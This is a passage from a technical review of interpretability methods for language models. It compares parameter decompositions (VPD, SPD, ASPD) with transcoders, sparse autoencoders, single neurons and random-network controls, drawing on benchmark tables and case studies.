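where $x$ is the current token's vector and $x'$ is the earlier token's. The index $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. Each read vector is common to all heads, while the write vector has a separate section $u^h$ for each head, so one pair can act in several heads at once.

Bushnaq and colleagues found such a pair in the second layer. The pair makes the model attend to the previous token, most strongly in one head but also in others. They deleted each query subcomponent in turn, and only deleting this pair's greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. A researcher who studied the heads separately could easily have attributed the behaviour to just one of them.

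The two subcomponents are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. A participant in the forum discussion of the paper pointed out that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all of them were needed on every token, and these subcomponents are close to that case. The importance penalty is lower when parts are deleted where they aren't needed, so it does little to separate parts that are always needed together.

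### Editing one subcomponent by hand

Because subcomponents are pieces of the actual weights, a researcher can change one directly. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that ":" would lead to "o". The edit must not affect colons elsewhere. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, chose one, and replaced its write vector $u$ with a vector $u'$ that raises the probability of "o":

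$$W' = W + (u'-u)\,v^\top$$

The read vector $v$ stays the same, so the new output should appear only where the old one did.

The researchers compared this hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They trained the additions on 10 or 947 examples to predict "o" and leave the model's other predictions unchanged. They then compared how much each method changed those other predictions at the same probability of "o". The hand edit changed these predictions less than LoRA with 10 examples did across all other text, but more near emoticons. LoRA with 947 examples changed them less than the hand edit did on both measures.

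The edit worked, but it was competitive only with little training data. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. They also measured success only on tokens where the chosen subcomponent is important, so the test can't detect emoticons that the subcomponent misses. The examples used to train LoRA came from the decomposition too, which suggests that VPD might also be useful for finding training data.

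A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, combined the two approaches by training selected subcomponents of the same decomposition. Its results improved when the author trained just the subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. This is a single informal trial but a useful test of the descriptions, because a subcomponent with a misleading description would have been a poor choice to train.

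## Parameter decompositions tested on larger pretrained models

VPD's published results come from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Researchers have made few attempts to decompose larger pretrained models. In an early one, from November 2025, Christensen and Smith applied VPD's predecessor, SPD, to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

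With so little data, a decomposition can match the model's output without capturing how the model computes it. A few rank-one matrices in the last layer could output "golf" directly, and the other layers would then need no active subcomponents. Christensen and Smith discouraged this by replacing only a random selection of the decomposed layers at a time and keeping the original weights in the rest.

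The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first layer's MLP were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only on "Woods". Removing these directions from the original weights lowered the probability of the right sport but had little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport.

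This shows that SPD can find useful places to edit, but we can learn little from two sentences about how the whole model works. Bushnaq and colleagues add that nobody applying SPD had tested whether adversarial masks change the output.

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues published tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the two larger models, VPD's components were barely more interpretable than chance, while a transcoder and a new method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), did much better on most measures.

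### One code for activations and weights

ASPD combines an SAE with a set of rank-one matrices. The SAE reads an activation $r$, usually from the residual stream near the matrix $W$, and turns it into a sparse code $z$. Each latent in the code switches one rank-one component on or off:

$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c,\qquad g_c=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } z_c>0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

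Here $x$ is the input to $W$, and $\hat y$ is the method's estimate of the true output $y=Wx$. Training minimises two errors together:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\lVert r-d(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $d$ is the SAE's decoder. In practice, Cao and colleagues divide each error by the variance of its target and give the two equal weight. BatchTopK keeps the code sparse.

The first error is the local learning signal, because it compares the matrix's own outputs, whereas VPD compares the model's final predictions, which depend on every later layer. The second error makes the code describe the activation, so that a component is active when some recognisable feature is present.

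Ideally, Cao and colleagues would have measured how much each component affects each activation feature and penalised components that affect many features. With 36,864 components and as many features, this would take about 1.4 billion measurements per training step. Sharing the code avoids this by pairing each component with one feature from the start. The method therefore assumes this pairing, and other tests are needed to check whether a component's effect matches its feature.

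### How a transcoder becomes a special case

Three changes turn ASPD into a transcoder. Let the code read the matrix's own input, so that $r=x$. Use each component's read vector to compute its latent, so that $z_c=v_c\cdot x$. Finally, drop the error for reconstructing $r$. A component is now active exactly when $v_c\cdot x$ is positive, which gives

$$\hat y=\sum_c \mathrm{ReLU}(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c.$$

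This is a transcoder without biases, which is why Cao and colleagues classify transcoders as a form of parameter decomposition. However, their version approximates a single matrix, while a PLT approximates a whole MLP, so a PLT latent isn't a candidate piece of either matrix in that MLP.

The two families therefore differ mainly in that VPD requires the components to add up to the original weights and requires that inactive components can be deleted in any combination. ASPD has neither requirement, so it is closer to a transcoder than to VPD.

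The matrix from the earlier two-by-two example shows why this matters:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

It turns feature P, along $(1,1)$, into $(4,2)$ and feature Q, along $(1,-1)$, into $(2,-2)$. If P and Q never occur together, ASPD could reproduce both outputs exactly with the components

$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B'=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

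as long as the code activates $A'$ on P and $B'$ on Q. But their sum is

$$A'+B'=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is nothing like $W$. Subtracting $A'$ from $W$ removes the output for P, as intended, but it also changes the output for Q from $(2,-2)$ to $(-2,-4)$. The code treats $A'$ as inactive on Q, yet an edit to the weights applies to every input. VPD's requirements would rule out this pair of components. With ASPD, only an editing test can show whether such damage occurs.

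### Three matrices and four methods

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: the MLP input matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix halfway through Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix halfway through Qwen-3-8B. They compared ASPD, the single-matrix transcoder, VPD, and VPD with ASPD's local error added to its loss. They trained each method on 2 billion tokens with a nominal L0 of 32, using 24,576 components for GPT-2 small and 36,864 for the other two models.

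Guessing would score 0.20 on the intruder test. The second measure was the overlap between the tokens that activate two components. If one component is active on "cat", "dog" and "horse" and another on "dog", "horse" and "cow", they share two of four tokens, so the overlap is 0.5. A lower overlap means the components are less redundant.

| Method | Intruder, GPT-2 | Intruder, Gemma | Intruder, Qwen | Overlap, GPT-2 | Overlap, Gemma | Overlap, Qwen |
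|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| VPD with local error | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

ASPD and the transcoder perform equally well on Qwen, within the margin of error, and ASPD performs much better on the other two models. VPD's two poor results on Gemma are probably related, because if components tend to be active on the same tokens, a passage from another component won't look like an intruder.

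ASPD's scores in this table mostly measure its SAE. The SAE's code alone determines when a component is active, so replacing every $u_c$ and $v_c$ with random vectors after training would leave the intruder and overlap scores unchanged. Residual-stream SAEs were already known to have interpretable latents. The transcoder's read vectors determine when its components are active, so its scores do depend on the components themselves.

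The transcoder may score low on Gemma because its input comes from inside a layer. Cao and colleagues found that a code trained on activations inside an MLP or attention layer can leave most components active on only a few unrelated tokens, and they suspect that those activations carry too little information. ASPD's code therefore takes its input from the residual stream. However, the transcoder did well on the Qwen matrix, whose input also comes from inside a layer.

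### Does a component write what its label suggests?

To test the components' output, Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of each matrix. For each of 200 components, they estimated which SAE feature it affected most. A language model compared nine passages that activated the component with nine that activated the feature, and gave a score of 3 if their meanings were similar, 2 if it was uncertain and 1 if they were different. The matching score is this score minus the score for random pairs, so 0 is chance, and the maximum is 2 if all the random pairs differ in meaning.

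On GPT-2 small, ASPD scored 1.02, the transcoder 0.94 and VPD 0.31. In the same order, the scores were 0.30, 0.27 and −0.02 on Gemma, and 0.61, 0.64 and 0.17 on Qwen. ASPD therefore has no clear lead over the transcoder when the test includes what a component writes. The two tests differ most clearly on Gemma, where ASPD's intruder score was more than twice the transcoder's but their matching scores were almost the same.

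### How precise are the edits?

The editing test comes closest to checking whether the components are useful pieces of the weights. Cao and colleagues picked a target feature from the separate SAE, found the components with the largest estimated effects on it, and subtracted them from $W$. They then ran the edited model and calculated

$$\text{localisation}=\frac{\text{change in the target feature}}{\text{change in all features, including the target}}.$$

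They also divided an edit's localisation, which is the target's share of the total change, by the localisation from deleting the same number of random components. Suppose an edit changes the target by 0.5 and all other features by a total of 9.5. Its localisation is $0.5/10=0.05$. If a random edit changes the target by 0.2 and the others by 9.8, its localisation is 0.02. The chosen edit is then 2.5 times as localised as the random one, but 95% of its change still falls on other features.

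The table gives the results for single targets, averaged over edits that deleted 1 to 50 components.

| Method | Localisation, GPT-2 | Ratio, GPT-2 | Localisation, Gemma | Ratio, Gemma | Localisation, Qwen | Ratio, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.040 | 3.1 | 0.013 | 2.7 | 0.053 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.049 | 3.0 | 0.012 | 4.3 | 0.050 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.017 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.9 |
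| VPD with local error | 0.007 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.7 | 0.021 | 1.1 |

On Qwen, ASPD's edits were about as precise as the transcoder's. ASPD's ratio was much higher because of the random edits. Dividing localisation by the ratio suggests that a random edit had a localisation of about 0.008 for ASPD and 0.020 for the transcoder. The same thing happened when Cao and colleagues edited several features at once. The ratios were 11.1 for ASPD and 2.0 for the transcoder, but the localisations were 0.044 and 0.039. On Gemma, the transcoder had the higher ratio, and the localisations were again nearly the same.

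The comparison with VPD is clearer because VPD had lower localisation and a lower ratio on every model. Editing VPD components chosen for their effect on a target was no more precise than editing components chosen at random.

The test favours ASPD and the transcoder in one respect, because it measures changes at the matrix's output, which is also where those two methods are trained. VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, so it can miss parts of the matrix's output that later layers don't use. Cao and colleagues also don't report reconstruction error or KL divergence for the four methods, so the results don't show how much accuracy each one lost in exchange for interpretability.

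### Why VPD did badly

One possible explanation is that the researchers counted VPD components as active when they hardly mattered. Bushnaq and colleagues had found that ignoring causal importances of 0.1 or less greatly improved VPD's intruder scores, so Cao and colleagues tried the same cutoff.

| Method | GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, any importance above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
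| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with local error, importance above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

With the cutoff, VPD matched the transcoder's score of 0.54 on GPT-2 small. On the larger models, the cutoff made little difference unless VPD also used the local error. Together, the two changes raised VPD's score on Gemma above the transcoder's 0.29, but it stayed well below ASPD's.

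Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's weakness to its learning signal, which has to pass back through all the later layers. The gains from the local error support this, but depth can't be the whole explanation. The decomposed matrix has 11 layers after it in GPT-2 small and 12 in Gemma, yet VPD did far better on GPT-2 small. The researchers also decomposed a different kind of matrix in each model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of matrix type.

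Decomposing a single matrix may put VPD at a disadvantage. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD on all 24 matrices of their model together, with one shared network predicting the importances. In a large model, one attention matrix may contribute so little to most predictions that many decompositions of it leave the output almost unchanged. The loss would then differ little between the right decomposition and the others.

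VPD may also have been poorly tuned. Cao and colleagues used the same VPD loss coefficients on all three models, although they found that the sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong. A version that adjusted the penalty automatically did no better, scoring 0.20 on Qwen, so the wrong level of sparsity probably isn't the main problem. They also trained VPD on about a sixth as many tokens as its developers had used for a much smaller model.

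Bushnaq and colleagues recommend judging a VPD run mainly by its loss under adversarial masks and its number of active subcomponents. Cao and colleagues don't report the loss under adversarial masks. They say they checked their code by reproducing baseline results, but they give no scores for the four-layer model on which VPD had worked. Their results are good evidence that VPD doesn't transfer easily to single matrices in larger models, but weaker evidence that it can't scale.

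The VPD paper came out five months before these tests. VPD's developers expected to have to improve the method as they scaled it up, because larger models might reveal problems they hadn't foreseen.

### Adding VPD's requirements to a transcoder

ASPD keeps VPD's rank-one components and its aim of using few of them on each input, but drops its aims of parameter faithfulness and robustness to ablation. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of adding these two aims to the single-matrix transcoder, but not to ASPD. The table gives the intruder scores.

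| Training | GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| With a penalty if components don't add up to $W$ | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| With random ablations | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Random ablations brought the transcoder close to chance on all three models, probably because of how a transcoder keeps its latents inactive. When $v_c\cdot x$ is negative, the ReLU sets the latent to zero, but the corresponding weight component would still write something if the training switched it on. The random masks switch on about half of the inactive components, more than 18,000 at once on Gemma or Qwen. Those components must shrink or cancel one another to leave the output intact, which leaves less freedom to specialise each one. The same constraint applies to VPD, but its importances come from a separate network, so an inactive subcomponent can have a read vector perpendicular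 to the input and write nothing when switched on.

The penalty for components that fail to add up to $W$ did less damage. It raised the matching score on GPT-2 small from 0.94 to 1.14 but lowered it on Qwen from 0.64 to 0.22. Better tuning might reduce these losses, or the transcoder's most interpretable components might reproduce the matrix's behaviour on common inputs without being pieces of the matrix.

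Removing the ablation losses from the version of VPD with the local error lowered the ratio for single-target edits from 0.3 to 0.1 on GPT-2 small, from 0.7 to 0.4 on Gemma and from 1.1 to 0.4 on Qwen. All these edits were poor, but the drop fits the purpose of the losses, which is to make components safe to remove separately. Cao and colleagues still think this property is valuable and should prevent feature splitting, but they leave building it into ASPD for future work.

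### A circuit across all of GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues also used ASPD to decompose all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 components each. They applied it to the IOI task, which MIB also uses, with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads involved, so Cao and colleagues knew where to look and roughly what each head should do.

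One of these is an induction head, which attends from the second "John" to the word after the first. ASPD found a query component active on names and a key component active on words that follow a name. When Cao and colleagues deleted both from the weights, the head stopped attending to that word. They also traced connections from this head, and from another that detects repeated words, to a later head that makes the model less likely to predict "John". Deleting a pair of components in the later head greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name.

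These deletions are good evidence that the components control where the heads attend. But ASPD found no component specific to "Mary" in the head that copies the name, and none for the word after "John" in the induction head. Many other components seemed to respond to words after a name, though only a few mattered here. Cao and colleagues suspect feature splitting may be the cause.

Part of the circuit's apparent order also comes from the method. To save computation, the query, key and value matrices in each layer share one code, as do the attention output matrix and the two MLP matrices. The 442,368 components therefore have only 147,456 separate activation patterns. The head that detects repeated words has a "John" component with the same index in its query, key and value matrices. The shared code guarantees that all three are active on the same tokens, so evidence that each one does something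 in its own matrix has to come from the deletions and the estimated effects.

The appendix gives settings for a VPD importance network that covers all of GPT-2 small, but the paper reports no scores from such a run. A full-model run would be a fairer test of VPD than the single-matrix tests, because it would train all the matrices together, as VPD's developers did.

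## Single neurons and random controls as baselines

A learned component is worth training only if it does something that simpler baselines can't. One baseline is the network's own neurons, which need no further training and reproduce each MLP exactly when all of them are kept. The other is a control that replaces the trained network's weights or part of the dictionary with random numbers. If a method scores as well on the control, its score isn't evidence that it found anything the network had learned.

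Early comparisons were weak tests of MLP neurons. Ameisen and colleagues only set weak neuron activations to zero, and both kinds of transcoder did far better than this baseline. In MIB, the "neurons" that beat SAE latents were entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Later work tested MLP neurons and used better methods to choose them.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. Earlier studies had used the entries of the MLP's output vector as their baseline. Those axes are largely arbitrary, because one could rotate them, adjust the later matrices to match, and leave the computation almost unchanged. The axes of the neurons inside the MLP are less arbitrary, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Using these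 neurons instead of the output entries made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The second improvement was a better estimate of each neuron's effect, a method called RelP. For a sentence $x$ and a version $x'$ with the subject's number changed, neuron $v$ gets the score

$$\bigl(v(x)-v(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb form. RelP computes the derivative with the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates fixed at their values on $x$. It needs one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients in the same tests.

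The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb when about 200 neurons were active and all the others were held at their average values. Holding only those 200 at their averages removed nearly all of it. SAE circuits needed about as many latents. But with integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAEs, so the similar circuit sizes depend on RelP. RelP helped neurons more than it helped SAE latents. The task is also simple, with four sentence templates.

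Arora and colleagues used neurons to repeat a case study in which Anthropic had used a CLT to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They didn't measure transcoders on this task. Their trace of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct kept 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand. These fell into the same six groups as the CLT's latents, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling each group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six. The matching groups are less convincing evidence than this, since they chose the neurons after seeing the earlier result. Rescaling just one "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read easily.

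*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) evaluates neurons on *SAEBench*. The table gives two of the scores for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. A lower absorption score is better.

| Units | Sparse probing | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.000 |
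| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.768 | 0.000 |
| Randomly initialised model | 0.798 | 0.007 |

Neurons came close to the learned latents on probing and beat them on absorption. Both results are less impressive given the last row, where an untrained model scored higher on probing than the trained model's ten strongest neurons and had less absorption than the SAE. A near-zero absorption score therefore doesn't show that the units are good.

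### The strongest neurons against open transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons directly with transcoders that other researchers had released. All the models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two read vectors. With $g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u=w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$, the neuron's activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$. Strong activations mostly occur when $g$ is large and positive, where $\sigma(g)\approx g$, so

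$$\sigma(g)\,u\approx gu=\tfrac14\bigl[(u+g)^2-(u-g)^2\bigr].$$

A strong positive activation therefore means that the input points along $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$, and a strong negative activation means that it points along $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one per sign, and keep the 32 to 128 strongest units on each token.

Without any correction, these neurons approximated the layers badly, with an FVU above 1 on Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a matrix to map the pruned output onto the true one. This brought KL below that of the transcoders on every model they tried, but FVU was still higher than the transcoders'. Adding a skip matrix lowered FVU but not KL. They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no effect on the model's predictions.

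That is plausible, but the neurons had an advantage because their correction matrix was trained partly on KL, whereas transcoders usually train on layer error alone. VPD's lead over transcoders had shrunk once the objectives matched. The matrix is also dense, and its entries (6.6 million for one layer of Gemma 3 4B) act on every token but don't count towards L0.

In single-unit sparse probing, neurons had the higher average AUC for all nine pairs of models and dictionaries, by 0.03 to 0.07. For Llama 3.1 8B, neurons did better on 79 of the 113 tasks, worse on 15, and about the same on 19. The tasks where transcoders did better were consistently those that required detecting a particular two-word phrase.

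Neurons fail most clearly on phrases, since the selected neurons' strongest examples almost never contain the phrase. Transcoder latents reached 75.6% on this test with a Gemma Scope transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, but two transcoders on Qwen 3 4B did much worse. An ordinary TopK version reached 2.6% and a Matryoshka version 21.7%, though both had similar AUCs. Neurons did much better in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where they reached 20.1%. This model splits each MLP into many small ones and uses a few per token. Together, the small MLPs have about nine times as many neurons per layer as Gemma 3 4B. The number of units to choose from and the way they were trained may matter as much as whether they are neurons or latents.

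In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

### Latents that copy a neuron

While comparing graphs of the same prompts, Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that many transcoder latents closely resembled individual neurons. They call a latent a neuron feature if its read and write vectors both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Chance can't produce such a match, since in Gemma 3 4B the neuron closest to a random direction would have a similarity of only about 0.09. But a latent can pass the threshold without matching the neuron closely, because a similarity of 0.6 leaves 64% of a vector's squared length in other directions.

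The table shows how common neuron features are two-thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, at a threshold of 0.6. Each transcoder has about 262,000 latents. The last column gives the share of latents that would be neuron features if every neuron had exactly one latent for each sign.

| Model | Share of latents | Share of activations | One latent per neuron and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 5.3% |
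| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 16.4% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but account for most of its activity, because they are active more than ten times as often as other latents. This helps reconcile the finding with Ye and colleagues' report that most transcoder latents have no similar neuron. Much of the rise with model size occurs because the larger models have more neurons to copy, while the transcoders stay the same size. In the 27B model, however, neurons must have several copies each.

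Neuron features' share of activations also depends on depth. Shabalin and Piotrowski averaged the results over each half of the model for 13 open transcoders (11 PLTs and two CLTs), using a threshold of 0.7. For the smaller Gemma 3 4B transcoder, the share rose from 22% in the first half to 53% in the second. It rose in 11 of the 13 transcoders, exceeded 50% in the second half for seven of them, and ranged from 14% to 59% overall.

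A neuron feature is usually more selective than its neuron and is active about a third as often. Some neuron features have recognisable functions. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight latents that clearly responded more at a certain position in a line of text, and seven of them followed a single neuron's response.

### Slopes and seeds

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron features are the only part of a transcoder that reliably corresponds to the original layer. For their first piece of evidence, they split each transcoder's Jacobian into the part from neuron features and the part from the other latents. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the other latents scored about 0.05. Results in other layers were similar.

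The second compares transcoders trained with different random seeds. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on the same layer and counted a latent as shared if its read and write vectors both had a similarity above 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other run.

| Latents in the transcoder | Shared between seeds | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
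| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In every row, at least about 90% of neuron features reappeared in the other run. Making the transcoder 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of shared latents, so most of the extra latents depended on the seed. VPD's subcomponents also vary between seeds. In the TopK transcoders, latents other than neuron features stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median similarity of 0.48, while neuron features had almost no similarity to theirs.

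### Latents made of several neurons

These tests could fail a latent that correctly describes what several neurons do together. Suppose $n$ neurons share one feature equally, with read vectors $e_i$ perpendicular to one another and write vectors $d_i$ likewise. A latent that reads the average of the $e_i$ and writes the combined output reproduces the layer's response to that feature perfectly. Yet its similarity with each neuron is only $1/\sqrt n$. That is 0.58 for three neurons, so a latent spread evenly over three or more never counts as a neuron feature. The Jacobians agree no better:

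$$\cos\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_ie_i^\top,\;\frac1n\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}d_ie_j^\top\Bigr)=\frac1{\sqrt n},$$

because the neurons respond to $n$ separate directions and the latent to one. With ten neurons, the perfect latent scores 0.32. Any one of the ten neurons would also score 0.32 by itself, though it supplies only a tenth of the output for that feature, measured by squared length.

This could explain the 0.05. If such latents described the entire layer, each would have to combine about 400 neurons, which seems like a lot, but 40 would be enough if they described only a tenth of it. The Jacobian test can't distinguish these latents from useless ones, and Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only slopes, not the effects of interventions.

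The seed test has a related weakness. Suppose two runs learn the same direction, but each latent keeps a similarity of $c$ to its own random start. Because the two starts are nearly perpendicular, the latents' similarity to each other can be at most about $1-c^2$. For $c$ above 0.55, this limit is below the 0.7 threshold, even though both runs learned the same direction. Some of the disagreement between TopK runs may therefore be noise left over from their random starts.

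Switching the activation function to JumpReLU changes the result much more. At a width of 262,000, a JumpReLU transcoder had 67,000 latents that recurred between seeds but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 of the stable latents (about 80%) were not neuron features. This case matters more than the TopK one because most of the 13 open transcoders use JumpReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these latents, which are the clearest evidence against the claim that only neuron features are stable.

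The share of neuron features also depends on initialisation. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialised the read vectors as noisy copies of neurons' directions, 92% of latents ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random initialisation. Reconstruction was slightly worse. Initialisation may therefore partly explain why some latents are far from any neuron and why others are close to one.

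Two of their case studies suggest that some latents represent real combinations of neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest activating examples were all "red". One of these latents had a write vector with a similarity of 0.73 to that of the first neuron, and 0.85 to a weighted sum of the write vectors of four neurons.

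The other case is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier work had found 28 important neurons in one layer. A transcoder for that layer had 87 latents that write to the same small subspace, and 63 of them closely matched neurons' write vectors. Deleting all 87 lowered accuracy from about 94% to 30.6%. Deleting only the 63 lowered it to 75.2%, and deleting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But deleting them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 points, so they do affect the model's addition, and they may carry a second copy of the same information.

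Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at two CLTs and found that the more of a latent's output goes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer writing is unfaithful. But the pattern could equally come from CLTs working as intended, since a latent that merges what neurons in several layers do would not closely resemble any of them.

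On balance, neuron features account for nearly all of a transcoder's agreement with the MLP's slopes in later layers. Anyone who claims that a transcoder captures more than this should first compare it with neurons. This doesn't mean the remaining latents are wrong.

### Training on a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had systematically tested the idea behind the random model in the *SAEBench* table in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes, and on versions of the same models with weights randomised in several ways, such as drawing every weight independently from a normal distribution. In many of these settings, the SAEs for random models had reconstruction and description-based scores similar to those of the SAEs for trained models.

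A judge can accurately describe a latent even when the network has random weights and has learned nothing about language. This is probably because random weights still pass on which tokens are present, so a latent can respond to a single word. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract latents are and routinely including a randomised network as a control.

The control shows that a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE's latents reflect something learned in training, though it doesn't show that SAEs of trained models are worthless. A random network has activations too, and an SAE may describe them correctly. The evidence is stronger for the Sparse Transformer's neurons, which scored far above trained dense networks on the same test.

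### Dictionaries that are partly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. They began with artificial data with known features: 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active, so its settings matched the data.

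When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs found almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. That level of reconstruction isn't unusually poor, since Draye and colleagues' CLTs explained 70 to 80% of the variance in real models.

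For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They fixed the write vectors at random directions in one control and the read vectors in another. In a third, the write vectors could move but had to stay within 37 degrees of their random starting directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The RAVEL scores come from the *SAEBench* test that swaps facts such as a city's country.

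| Measure | Fully trained | Write vectors near random start | Random write vectors | Random read vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Sparse probing, one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL (BatchTopK) | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The control with nearly random write vectors scored 0.88 on description-based interpretability, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that none of these four measures is enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

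The evidence is strong for probing, where random write vectors did not lower scores, probably because some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any given concept. However, Chanin's audit found that probing scores tracked the true quality of SAEs fairly well on artificial data, so probing may still help to rank trained SAEs. The other results are less damaging than the summary suggests. Both fully frozen controls explained much less variance and scored clearly lower on RAVEL. With random read vectors, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a test where guessing gets 0.5.

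The only control that scored competitively was the SAE whose write vectors could move up to 37 degrees from their random starting directions. By a rough calculation, the closest of 74,000 random directions to a given feature in this model is about 84 degrees away. Moving it 37 degrees toward the feature brings it within about 47 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.68. The transcoder's latents were only slightly closer, on average, to the true write vectors in the Sparse Transformer. This SAE can therefore still learn a good deal about the network, so its high scores are weaker evidence against the measures.

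Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They didn't test transcoders and don't claim that the same gaps would appear in them, but the controls would work the same way, since transcoders also have read and write vectors that can be frozen. Freezing suits VPD less well, because its parts must add up to the original weights, and random parts would leave most of those weights in the remainder. A decomposition of an untrained network would be a better control. If its subcomponents passed the intruder test as often as a trained network's, the test results would depend more on the text than on the model.
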